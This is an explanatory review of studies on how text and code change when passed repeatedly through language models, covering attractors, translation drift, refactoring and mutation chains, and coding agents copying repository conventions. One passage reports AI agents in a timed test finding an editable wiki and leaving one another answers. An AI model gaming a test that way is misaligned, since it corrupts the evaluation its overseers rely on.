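A slope near zero shows only that the starting text no longer predicts the final one. If a model replaced every text with a random one from a library, the slope would be zero and the formula would give an attractor of full strength, even though the final texts had nothing in common. The formula also finds only one attractor, because a straight line has only one fixed point. Positivity in the Llama 3 chains split into two clusters, so the formula could place the attractor between them, where few texts lie. Perez and colleagues checked the method by fitting lines to the first ten generations and comparing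 the predictions with the texts after 50 generations. The distributions had moved in the predicted directions.

### Tasks, properties and fine-tuning

Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition, but the strengths varied widely. Attraction was strongest for "continue" and weakest for "rephrase", with an estimated gap of 0.22 to 0.42 on the scale from 0 to 1. Part of this gap comes from the tasks themselves, since a model that passes on only its continuation need not keep any of the text it received. A further experiment on the smaller Llama model avoided that problem by keeping the task the same and varying the size of the change requested, from "very minor" to "radical". For every property except length, attraction grew as the model was allowed to change more.

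Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and its values quickly converged to a narrow range near zero. Length had the weakest attractors on average. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them. In chains that alternated between two models, the attractor usually fell between the attractors for each model alone.

Perez and colleagues compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Fine-tuning shifted the attractors for length and difficulty towards shorter and harder texts, but barely moved those for toxicity and positivity. It also made the toxicity attractor stronger and the difficulty attractor weaker. Perez and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthens attractors where people's preferences are strong and uniform, as they are about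 rudeness. They tested only two pairs of models, so the pattern is tentative.

A test of single outputs can rank models in the wrong order. In one comparison, Mistral-7B's text was less toxic than the smaller Llama model's after the first rewrite, but after nine generations Llama's was much less toxic than Mistral's.

### Errors that build up in translation

Repeated copying can also corrupt a text without changing it in any consistent direction. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to translate English documents into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after his load fell off and wrecked a car. In the version produced after ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined instead. In the version after 100 rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock,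 and the story now included an explosion.

Another model checked each version against the facts in the original. News articles lost facts about five times as fast when translated through Thai as when translated through French. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models had been trained on too little Thai. They measured only how far each text had moved from the original, so their results don't show whether different texts became more alike.

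A lower temperature and a stricter prompt both reduced the damage. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next word. With the temperature near zero, Llama lost a few facts in the first two rounds of translation between English and French and then stabilized, while at 1.0 it kept losing them. Stricter translation instructions preserved more of the facts and wording. Both tests used one model and 30 documents.

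### Chains on models from 2025 and 2026

Texts also converged when passed along chains of a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain, and ran 100 chains of 100 steps from each. At each step, they asked the model to share the important parts of the message with the next AI agent. On a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4.

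The five more assertive versions started an average of 3.06 points above the other five and finished 0.25 above them, as the model added doubt to the confident versions and removed it from the tentative ones. That implies a slope of about 0.08, so the formula above gives this attractor a rough strength of 0.92.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found that repeated paraphrasing mostly made sentences sound more certain. They had five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, paraphrase sentences five times in succession. Claude Haiku had raised the expressed certainty of 20% of sentences from radiology reports after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share that became less certain stayed below 15% for four of the five models. This could still be convergence on a moderate level of certainty, because the radiology sentences contained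 many hedges and so had more room to rise than to fall. But Claude and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the scientific findings that were already confident, which such convergence would not explain.

Whether one rewrite is enough to reveal the change depends on the material. Nearly all of the shift in the scientific findings came with the first paraphrase, as it did in Acerbi and Stubbersfield's summaries, but the shift in the radiology sentences kept growing with further rewrites, as Perez and colleagues would have predicted. Neither of the 2026 studies reused the stories about stereotypes and threats, so they don't show whether current models have those human-like biases.

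Strict prompts help only partly. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty, the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty fell from 51% to 40%. The remaining changes raised and lowered certainty about equally often. Larger models also altered certainty. In single rewrites, Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 56% of the findings it turned into news and 27% of the radiology sentences it paraphrased.

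The advice to lower the temperature is less well supported. In single rewrites, Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely next word increased distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly towards greater certainty. A low temperature removes random errors, which probably caused much of the damage in the translation chains, but it leaves systematic bias in place and may strengthen it.

A text's wording may keep changing even after its length or degree of certainty has settled, just as many different functions can share the same security flaw. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase single sentences repeatedly. When the models always chose the most likely next word, the chains soon fell into short loops. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated indefinitely between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue".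 When GPT-4o-mini chose its words with some randomness, between 66% and 76% of its chains were still producing new sentences after 450 rephrasings.

### Convergence on the learner's prior

Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish gave a different explanation of why chains converge in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning with Bayesian Agents* (2007). In their model, each learner infers a rule, such as a grammar, from examples and then produces examples for the next learner. Learners start with a prior, a set of expectations about which rules are likely. They combine it with the examples using Bayes' theorem, then pick a rule at random in proportion to its resulting probability. In the long run, the chance that a learner holds a given rule equals that rule's prior probability, regardless of the examples that started the chain.

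The reason is a balance of flows. Write p(h) for the prior probability of rule h, p(d | h) for the chance that a learner with rule h produces examples d, and p(d) for the overall chance of d under the prior. The chance that a teacher with rule h has a pupil who picks rule h′ is:

p(h → h′) = Σ p(d | h) · p(d | h′) · p(h′) / p(d), summed over all possible examples d

Multiplying the probability of switching from h to h′ by p(h) gives an expression that stays the same when h and h′ are swapped. So if learners hold the rules in proportion to the prior, as many switch from h to h′ as from h′ to h, and the proportions don't change. Chains reach this state from any starting point as long as learners can get from any rule to any other.

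For instance, suppose learners expect variant A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Each sees one example, which matches the teacher's variant 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a learner who sees A picks A 97% of the time, and one who sees B picks A 31% of the time. Pupils whose teacher uses A switch to B about 9.4% of the time, while pupils whose teacher uses B switch to A about 37.4% of the time. Equal numbers switch each way when 80% of the population uses A, which matches A's prior probability.

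The result changes if learners always choose the most probable variant instead of picking at random. In the same example, they would copy whatever they saw, errors would be equally likely in both directions, and A would settle at 50%. If examples matched the teacher's variant only 70% of the time, these learners would choose A even after seeing B, and A would take over completely. A mild expectation can therefore have no effect or make one variant universal. Experiments with people have found the second outcome. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes chains in which adults learned a miniature language that varied unpredictably. Each learner had only a weak bias against the variation, but the variation gradually disappeared.

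Perez and colleagues prefer their own approach because it needs only the measured values of a property and doesn't assume that language models have priors in the sense that people do. The Bayesian account explains more if its assumptions hold, since it derives the end state from the learner's expectations, whereas a regression line only describes how the texts changed. The Bayesian account also predicts a lasting mixture of variants instead of a single point, which would fit the two clusters in the Llama chains.

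The experiments don't yet show which account is right. Texts ended up more positive under "take inspiration" and "continue" than under "rephrase", which seems to count against a fixed prior, but a Bayesian can reply that the prior depends partly on the instructions. Geng and colleagues also found that their random chains had not settled into a stable mixture after 500 steps, so even a correct account of the end state may not describe the texts people see in practice.

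### Where chains of prose differ from code

Nothing in these chains rejects a bad copy. The story about the compensated car still reads as news, so the next model translates it as readily as the original. A program with an equivalent error may fail to compile or fail a test, and the agent would have to repair it before passing it on. Such checks can slow convergence. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) followed LLaMA-2 through successive rounds of training on model-generated text and found that filtering the text for quality roughly halved the speed of convergence. However, compilers and tests do not cover everything, and an attractor in the parts they miss could be as strong as any in prose. Measuring its strength would require experiments that pass programs along chains of models.

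A single line of transmission also gives a model no choice of what to copy. Each session receives one text and has to use it, so the experiment measures transformation and can't reveal a preference for popular, successful or prestigious sources. The nearest thing to a choice is when variants share a text. Ghafouri and Ferrara passed along four arguments about a policy, either separately or together. A weak environmental argument for denser housing kept 34% of its content when passed along alone and 14% when it shared a text with the other three. A strong argument for free speech kept 18% alone and 27% in a shared text. Across all eight arguments in two debates, sharing a text reduced retention by 15 percentage points for weak arguments and 3 for strong ones, but with so few arguments that difference could be due to chance.

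The tasks also required the models to rewrite the whole text. A coding agent can change three lines of a file and leave the other 300 as they were, and attraction cannot act on lines that no agent rewrites. The attraction strengths in these experiments therefore likely overstate how fast code in a repository changes.

Texts passed along chains of models may be a better guide to the prose that agents maintain alongside code, such as instruction files and notes, when an agent condenses it instead of editing a line. Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details of a 195-word news article. After 100 steps, the text had shrunk to about 50 words and kept about nine of the details. The name of the city survived in every chain, but half of the hedges were gone after one step. The rule "usually avoid this library" could lose "usually" in the same way.

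## Programs rewritten again and again by language models

Researchers can run a rewritten program to see whether it still works, which they can't do with a rewritten story. They can also compare its structure exactly with that of the previous version. In two experiments from 2026, models rewrote programs repeatedly, and every valid version went on to the next round regardless of quality. Any consistent direction in the changes therefore came from the model and its instructions, not from selection among valid versions.

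### Five rounds of refactoring

Refactoring code means changing its structure without changing what it does. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) had GPT-5.1 refactor 230 Java files for readability over five rounds, repeating the same request each round on the previous round's output. The files came from a public teaching collection of algorithms and already followed good practice. Each request ran in a new session with the temperature set to zero.

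The experiment also used two damaged versions of each file, one with meaningless names and comments and one with no comments. The table shows the share of lines that GPT-5.1 left unchanged in each round.

| Starting version | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 76% | 86% | 89% | 92% |
| Meaningless names and comments | 31% | 65% | 80% | 87% | 90% |
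| No comments | 44% | 71% | 82% | 87% | 89% |

GPT-5.1 changed more than half of the original files in the first round, although the files needed little work, and then made fewer and fewer changes. The pattern is similar for prose. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), GPT-5.5 repeatedly revised the abstracts of research papers and made most of its edits in the first few rounds.

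Early on, GPT-5.1 moved pieces of code into small, separate methods (named blocks of code that other code can call). This lengthened the average file from 56 lines of code to about 73 and raised its number of methods from 3.1 to about 6. All three versions ended with about the same number of code lines and methods. Peitek and colleagues conclude that the model has an internal notion of readable code and rewrites different inputs to fit it more closely.

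The matching totals are weaker evidence for an attractor than they seem. Changing names and deleting comments doesn't affect the number of code lines or methods, so the three versions started with the same numbers of both, which then rose together. Testing for an attractor would require files that start with different numbers of methods, and averages can't show whether those files ended up closer together. Inline comments did converge from different starting points, though the numbers are very small. Files that had them went from an average of 1.3 to 0.2, and files that started without comments also ended at about 0.2.

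Other features did not converge. Files that started without comments still had fewer comment lines than the others after five rounds, so the amount of documentation in a file depended partly on how much it had inherited. The exact text did not converge either. Peitek and colleagues scored the similarity of matched lines from 0 to 1, leaving out insertions and deletions. Similarity between the original files and their comment-free copies fell from 0.98 to about 0.87, while similarity in the pairs that included the version with meaningless names rose only slightly, from 0.85 to about 0.87. Two nearly identical versions of a program therefore became less alike, even though each one settled down.

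### Endless renaming and broken tests

When the request put special emphasis on naming, GPT-5.1 renamed something on 20.5% of the lines of the original files in an average round, compared with 4.9% under the general request. The rate was still about as high in the last rounds, so the files had not stabilized. These percentages overstate the number of naming decisions, since renaming a variable that appears on ten lines counts ten times.

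Some of the renaming went back and forth within a small set of similar names. Each session included only the current file, with no record of the names replaced in earlier sessions. If `total` and `sum` are about equally good names for a variable, repeated requests for better names can switch it between the two indefinitely. When the request emphasized comments instead, GPT-5.1 changed many comments in the first round and, on the original files, made few further changes after that.

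Peitek and colleagues also ran unit tests, which check that a piece of code gives the expected results, on the 154 files that had usable ones. GPT-5.1 had not seen the tests. The researchers reversed its name changes where they could and reviewed the failures by hand, so that changes such as a reworded error message did not count as faults. Of 59,489 test results, 1,070 (1.8%) were failures, and each round lowered the pass rate by less than one percentage point. Most faults affected unusual cases such as empty input, and a later round occasionally repaired one. But if every rewrite made half a percent of the passing tests fail and nothing was repaired, about a fifth of the tests would fail after fifty rewrites.

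The main experiment used one model and ran each chain once. An earlier version with GPT-4.1 mini showed the same trends, and larger models seemed to the researchers to make more changes.

### Three hundred mutations in a small language

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied much longer chains. Some systems search for better programs by having a language model mutate existing ones and keeping the versions that score well. Unlike a refactoring, a mutation may change what the program does. The researchers removed the scoring to see where the mutations led on their own.

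They used a small language for steering a simulated agent around a grid. One very short program in it is:

`IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD)`

This turns the agent left if there is a wall ahead and otherwise moves it forward. The researchers also recorded each program's skeleton, which keeps the structure but replaces the details with placeholders:

`IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION)`

Changing `TURN_LEFT` to `TURN_RIGHT` gives a new program with the same skeleton, while putting the whole program inside a loop gives a new skeleton. The language has four tests, three directions and four actions, so even this skeleton has 4 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 192 possible programs.

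At each of 300 steps, the model received the current program, the rules of the language and a one-line instruction. If its answer broke the rules, the software prompted it again until it gave a valid one. The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 50 paraphrases of a request for a mutated program. Each instruction was used in three chains, which started from a small, a medium and a large program, for a total of 150 chains.

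For comparison, the researchers ran chains with a conventional random mutation, which replaces a random part of the program with randomly generated code. These chains visited an average of about 270 different programs and 143 skeletons. The median chain written by the model visited about ten skeletons, and 87% of the model's chains visited fewer than 20.

Starting from a longer program gave the model more details to vary, but the structure varied only slightly more. Across the 50 instructions, the model produced a median of 37 different programs from the small starting program and 150 from the large one, while the median number of skeletons rose only from 7 to 9. Counting distinct programs would therefore overstate how much variety the model produces.

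Many chains ended up in short cycles. In one, the model spent most of the 300 steps alternating between two programs, even though sampling at temperature 1.0 allowed other outputs. As with the renaming, the model's input contained only the current program, so nothing in it showed that the next mutation would undo the last one. Other chains had several attractors: they stayed near one program for dozens of steps, jumped to a very different one and got stuck again.

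### The effect of prompts and models on the mutations

Gurkan and colleagues ran four of the instructions 30 times each from the medium starting program. The table shows the average number of different programs and skeletons per chain.

| Instruction | Programs | Skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
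| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" | 52 | 1.7 |

The instruction to explore produced about as much variety as random mutation. The model can evidently produce new structures, but it usually doesn't when the instruction is for something smaller.

The random baseline is a somewhat unfair comparison because random mutation can replace half a program at once, whereas a model that follows a request for a small mutation should mostly leave the structure alone. But following that request doesn't explain why the model produced only 52 different programs in 300 steps. More than a billion programs share the skeleton of the medium starting program, so a process that changed one random detail at a time would seldom return to an earlier program.

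Similar instructions could have very different effects. A request for a variant that "introduces a change to the existing structure" led to between 4 and 7 skeletons, depending on the starting program. A request for an alternative version "with structural changes" led to between 47 and 55.

The choice of model mattered at least as much. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs, all with the same skeleton. With reasoning, where the model works through the problem in text before answering, GPT-5 Mini produced up to 301 programs with no repeats, and up to 225 skeletons. Both GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite produced more variety with reasoning than without it.

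The researchers tested only those two models both with and without reasoning, and they ran each combination of model and prompt once. GPT-5 Mini without reasoning made so many invalid programs that they allowed it 15 retries instead of 5, which may have affected how varied its programs were. Still, the result suggests that chains of small models without reasoning poorly predict how agents that reason before they edit will behave.

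### Code growth under vague requests

Developers often ask for something vaguer than a mutation or a refactoring. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) gave four models 50 data-science programming problems, followed by eleven requests to improve the answer, make it better or refine it. Each request came with only the previous answer. By the twelfth version, Claude Sonnet 4's code had 24 to 44 times as many lines as its first answer, depending on the wording of the request. Code from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, grew to 22 to 34 times its original length. Code from GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3.1 model grew to only about two to five times its original length.

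When asked to make the code better, Claude Sonnet 4 had expanded it to 26 times its original length by the fourth version and 44 times by the fifth, after which the length stayed roughly level. This looks like an attractor, a length that repeated rewriting settles at, but the experiment capped each answer at 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so some chains of rewrites may have stopped growing because they reached the cap.

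More specific requests limited the growth but did not prevent it. Claude Sonnet 4's code grew about tenfold when the request was for readability and fourteenfold when it was for speed. The Java files that GPT-5.1 refactored grew by only 30% in five rounds. That experiment used a different model and started with complete files, and a short answer can multiply in length much more easily than a complete file.

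The longer programs were usually not better. In many chains, the share of programs that passed the tests fell close to zero by the fourth version. After its first answer, the model no longer had the original problem, which described what the tests required, whereas an agent in a repository can usually reread its task and run the tests. The wording of the vague requests is also uncertain, because the version in the main text includes a statement that the code can be better, while the version in the appendix includes a statement that it is good.

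Code that kept passing its tests could still get worse in other ways. In one chain, a plotting program passed its tests in 10 of 12 versions while the model added one small speed improvement after another. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how well the code suited the size of the problem, and the rating fell from 7 out of 10 to 1.

### Whether the common form is better code

Convergence would be good for a repository if it made the code easier to read and maintain. Peitek and colleagues did not measure readability, and studies of single rewrites have produced conflicting results on it.

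In *From Human to Machine Refactoring*, Midolo, Tramontana and Di Penta (2026) had GPT-4o mini refactor 100 Python classes ten times each, starting from the original each time. The new versions had fewer style warnings, but the average score from an automated readability tool fell from 0.62 to 0.60, and 71% of the classes scored worse. The decline is probably real, though small, because the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.038 to −0.010, which excludes zero. Midolo and colleagues call the difference not significant, but they tested only for an improvement. One reason for the decline was that the model replaced simple repeated code with abstract helper methods.

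*Automated Extract Method Refactoring with Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reported a more favourable result, with nine developers finding code refactored by three open models easier to read than the originals. But the developers had rated the originals slightly below neutral, whereas Midolo and colleagues started with model solutions from a benchmark. Both results would make sense if models move code towards middling quality, improving poor code and slightly worsening good code. The studies used different models and measures, so this is only a guess.

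Readability scores and ordinary unit tests can miss the removal of a security check. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had GPT-4o revise ten secure programs for ten rounds. The later versions contained more vulnerabilities than the early ones, including when the request was just to improve the code. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) examined 96 chains of GPT-4o revisions and reports that security declined at a rate of 28.6% even when prompts explicitly asked for more secure code. Some revisions removed the code that checks input.

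Both studies used an older model, and neither shows that insecure code is an attractor. Vulnerabilities could instead accumulate because each rewrite loses something different, as happened with facts in the translation chains. To establish an attractor, researchers would also have to start with insecure programs and see whether they ended up with flaws similar to those in the programs that started secure.

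### Whether models return to the most frequent code in their training data

A model might also favour a form because it saw that form most often in training. Peitek and colleagues tested a version of this idea by repeating their experiment on 17 Java files from projects created after GPT-5.1's training data ends. The results were similar, so the model was not just recalling improved versions of files it had memorized. But testing on new files does not rule out that the model was following the most common style of Java.

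*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) offers some support for the idea. Simple statistical models trained on human code predicted AI-written code fairly well, while models trained on AI-written code did much worse at predicting human code. This would happen if language models mainly use the most common human patterns and leave out the rest.

Bugs fit this explanation less well. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) compared buggy code with its corrected versions and found that language models' training data contained fewer of the bugs than the fixes, yet the models tended to reproduce the bugs more often. Their output depended heavily on whether the training data contained the bug, the fix or both, so overall frequency doesn't fully predict what a model will write.

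The mutation chains are also evidence against the idea that models converge on certain programs simply because those programs were common in training data. The grid language was small and had only a few commands, so its programs are unlikely to have been common in training data, yet the chains converged severely. A broader habit learned from other code, such as a preference for certain simple structures, could still have caused this. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's chains varied more when it used reasoning, even though its training was the same. Training frequency may determine which forms a model produces most easily, but how the model works out its answer affects whether it keeps returning to them.

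### How far the prompt determines the attractor

The prompt has a large effect. The general request for readability roughly doubled the number of methods in the Java files, while the request that emphasized naming left it almost unchanged. In the mutation chains, a single instruction removed most of the convergence.

Results differ for single programs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs from the same model resembled one another much more than programs from different models, and that the prompting strategy made much less difference. The prompts in that study may have contained more similar instructions. Repetition could also explain the different results, since slight tendencies build up over 300 steps.

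The prompts also leave many choices to the model. GPT-5.1 split methods when asked for readability, although the prompt didn't mention splitting them. In the study by Midolo and colleagues, GPT-4o mini's most frequent change was also to move code into new methods. That prompt did include a list of possible refactorings, and the three that the model applied most often were the first three in the published list, so the order may have influenced its choices.

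An attractor for code therefore depends on both the model and the instruction. In a repository, developers seldom give the same instruction many times in a row. One agent adds a feature, another fixes a bug, and a third speeds up a slow function. None of these experiments alternated between such tasks, so they can't show whether the effects of different instructions would cancel out, or whether a habit that persists across many instructions, such as splitting code into small methods, would gradually spread through the codebase.

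## Existing code against a model's default choices

In the chains of rewrites, a model never had to choose between conflicting files, or between existing code and what it would otherwise have written. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested both situations in 5,625 trials. In each trial, a coding agent added a feature to a fresh copy of a repository. The researchers had edited most of these repositories so that the existing code favoured one of two equally valid ways of writing something.

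The four agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Most trials used a small task manager, a Python web service with six endpoints, the addresses at which other programs can request data or changes. Three endpoints create, update and list tasks, and three do the same for projects, each in its own file. The agent had to add an endpoint that returns a single task.

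One choice it faced was how to send the task's identifier. The database stores a whole number, and the endpoint can return it unchanged or convert it to text:

```python
return {"id": task.id}        # sent as 1
return {"id": str(task.id)}   # sent as "1"
```

Hidden tests accepted either version. Zhu and colleagues set up five other choices in the same way and ran each combination of agent, choice and repository 15 times.

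### Default choices and their reversal

With all six endpoints deleted, the agents had no example to follow, but they made the default choice in 359 of 360 runs. They returned identifiers as numbers, named fields in the style `project_id` instead of `projectId`, and called a true-or-false field `completed` instead of `is_completed`. They returned the data directly instead of wrapping it in an outer field called `data`. If a task didn't exist, they built the "not found" response on the spot instead of raising an error for central code to handle. They looked up priority labels in a dictionary, Python's lookup table, except in one Sonnet run that used a chain of `if` statements.

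Zhu and colleagues point out that each default is the most direct way to do the job, with no extra conversion, wrapper or layer. But the remaining database code stored identifiers as numbers and called a field `project_id`, so an agent that returned both unchanged was to some extent following existing code. Whatever the reason, models from two companies made the same choices, so a project would gain little variety in small choices like these by switching between those models.

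When all six endpoints used the opposite of the agents' default form, agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs. For example, they chose a dictionary in 59 of 60 runs without examples, but in none of 60 when every endpoint used an `if` chain. One departure in 360 copies is a rate of about 0.3%, close to the low error rate in the worked example at the start, where agents' preferences decided which variant won.

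The prompt in these runs told the agent to follow the conventions of the existing code, without saying what they were. So the runs show that agents can recognise a convention and follow it against their own default, but not how often they would do so unasked.

### Local files and sibling files

Repositories are rarely that uniform, so for each form, Zhu and colleagues varied how many of the three task files used it while the project files used the other. They call the task files local because the new endpoint also deals with tasks, and they call the project files siblings. The table shows how often the agents adopted form B when one, two or all three local files used it and every sibling file used form A.

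| Choice | Form A | Form B | One file | Two files | Three files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `1` | `"1"` | 22% | 82% | 100% |
| Field name | `project_id` | `projectId` | 12% | 60% | 100% |
| Response | data alone | data in a wrapper | 0% | 7% | 78% |
| True-or-false field | `completed` | `is_completed` | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| Missing task | direct response | raised error | 45% | 70% | 100% |
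| Priority label | `if` chain | dictionary | 45% | 72% | 100% |
| All six | | | 21% | 49% | 96% |

Agents never used form B when no local file used it. Form A is the default in every row but the last. The number of local examples needed to change what agents wrote varied widely between choices. After one example, agents often wrote code that raised an error, but they almost never wrote `is_completed` until all three local files had names of that kind.

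Sibling files rarely influenced the agents' choices. When only sibling files used form B, agents adopted it in 13 of 1,079 runs, and even when all three sibling files used it, the rate was 4%. In seven of those 13 runs, form B was the dictionary, which the agents would have chosen without any example. The agents had not simply missed the sibling files. In all 45 of Sonnet's runs on identifiers in which a project file used text, the project files appeared in its context, and in 22 of them Sonnet discussed the mismatch but still followed the task files.

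Project files mattered more when they agreed with the task files. Sonnet used the wrapper in 8 of 15 runs when only the task files had it and in all 15 when the project files had it too. For Opus, the count rose from 9 to 15. Sonnet and Opus were the only agents that did not always follow the pattern in three task files.

The local files were closer to the new endpoint in both subject and location in the repository, and the experiment can't show which mattered. Either would tend to keep a pattern within one part of a codebase. Something similar happened outside the laboratory in June 2026, when AI agents taking a timed test for OpenAI discovered that a small public wiki accepted their edits and began leaving one another answers. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, compared the wording each agent used with the wording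 it could have seen. In 348 cases, the more common form on the page differed from the more common form in recent use across the wiki, and agents followed the page 72% of the time. The wiki's pages became internally consistent but different from one another. A repository in which agents mostly follow local files should develop the same way, with one convention for tasks and another for projects.

### The effect of which file holds the example

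Adding a second example of form B also changes which files contain it. To separate the effect of number from that of position, Zhu and colleagues moved the examples between files while keeping their number fixed. When a single text identifier was in the file that lists tasks, Sonnet used text in 10 of 15 runs. It did so in 3 of 15 runs when the identifier was in the update file, and in 1 of 15 when it was in the create file.

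Where the examples appeared could matter more than how many there were. Sonnet followed a single `projectId` in the list file in 11 of 15 runs, but never followed two examples in the create and update files. GPT-6 Sol never adopted text identifiers when the two examples were in the create and update files, but did so in all 15 runs when they were in the update and list files. Position had no detectable effect on Opus, which ignored a single text identifier in any file and usually followed two.

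Zhu and colleagues don't explain the influence of the list file. A likely reason is that listing tasks is the existing job most like returning a single task. Both only read data, while the other two endpoints change it. Distance in the text is a less likely cause. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) put a fact that an edit required at various points in a 128,000-character context, and agents used it as reliably at the far end as next to the edit. But nothing in the context conflicted with those facts, and distance may matter more when two examples conflict.

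Converting the right file could therefore do more to change a convention than converting two others. The number of files that use a pattern is also a poor guide to what the next agent will write.

### The same tests in open-source projects

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison of local and sibling files in four open-source projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript. This time they gave the agents no guidance about the choice. When the agents chose how to report errors, all 945 working solutions that the researchers could classify followed the local files, and changing the sibling files made no difference.

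Agents were again less likely to copy the wrapper. When the local files used it, 148 of 210 working solutions did too, or 70%. This is a better measure of copying than the overall rate at which solutions followed the local files, which was 85% (355 of 417), because 207 of those 355 matched files that returned the data alone, as agents do by default. The rate of copying the wrapper varied widely between projects. Sonnet used it in every run on two of them and in none of its 30 runs on the Go project.

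In at least some cases, agents copy a non-default form without much prompting. The open-source trials covered only two choices, and each project fixed the number of files that could hold an example, so nobody has yet measured how the number and position of examples affect copying in an established codebase.

### Written rules against code examples

A developer who wants new code to differ from the old can state a rule or show an example. Zhu and colleagues compared the two in a repository where all six endpoints used the form the developer no longer wanted. The rule named the new form and stated that it took precedence over existing code. The example was a line of code in the new form, with no such statement. Both were part of the task description, and a run succeeded only if it adopted the new form and passed the tests.

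| Agent and choice | No guidance | Rule | Example | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, text identifier | 0 of 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Sol, text identifier | 0 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6, wrapper | 0 | 15 | 8 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Sol, wrapper | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total of 60 | 0 | 59 | 38 | 60 |

Sonnet accounts for the whole difference between rules and examples. GPT-6 Sol followed a line of code in the task as if it were an instruction. Sonnet did not follow that line for identifiers, even though identifiers were the choice on which it had most readily copied a single example from the repository.

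The rule worked as well in an instruction file as in the task description, succeeding in all 60 runs for each. In the four open-source projects, a rule in the instruction file raised the success rate for the wrapper from 0 of 120 runs to 117 of 120.

The rule contained both a plain instruction and a claim to priority, so this comparison can't show which of them caused the result. Two other experiments suggest that the instruction alone is enough. Mohammadi and colleagues found that agents followed a written standard in all 39 trials where it contradicted working code, even when this meant writing worse code. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another. They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol, and 90.1%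 of the agents' choices matched the file. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two kinds of text reach the model. A harness passes on an instruction file as an instruction, while code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that text hidden in a web page or file can't take control of an agent. To test this, they added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, stating that agents should follow the code where it disagrees with the documentation. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

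That fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because an agent might obey a clear sentence about exactly this conflict for other reasons. Sonnet's behaviour also shows that how text reaches the model isn't the only thing that matters. In 22 of 30 runs, it followed the repository over the example in the task description. A written rule is less ambiguous than a line of code, which can be an order or just an illustration.

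An instruction file can spread a variant faster than existing code can. Existing code preserves a convention file by file, whereas one line in an instruction file can shift nearly all new code in a project to the other form at once.

### Whether the copying is conformist

Agents adopted form B 21% of the time when one in three local files used it, and 49% of the time when two in three did. Conformist agents use the majority form more often than its share of the files, so they would have adopted form B less than 33% of the time in the first case and more than 67% in the second. Adoption was below form B's share in both cases, so the pooled data don't show conformity. They instead suggest a preference against form B, which was the non-default form in five of the six choices.

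A preference of this kind can be added to the earlier formula for conformist copying as a weight, w. If p is the share of form B:

probability of adopting B = w·pᵅ / (w·pᵅ + (1 − p)ᵅ)

As before, α above 1 means conformity. A weight w below 1 means that a file with form B counts for less than a file with form A. The two mixed levels give α = 0.93 and w = 0.50, so on average agents copied the forms almost in proportion to how common they were, but gave form B half the weight. The formula has to fit because it has two unknowns and there are only two data points, so the fit is no evidence that the formula is right. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) uses two similar quantities, the pull of the majority and the models' own preference, for groups of language models that choose between two opinions.

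These results also suggest that the default acted more like a content bias, which affects the choice between existing variants, than like an attractor, which would lead agents to rewrite whatever they read. Agents tended to pick the default when both forms were present, but when every file used the other form, they almost never changed it to the default.

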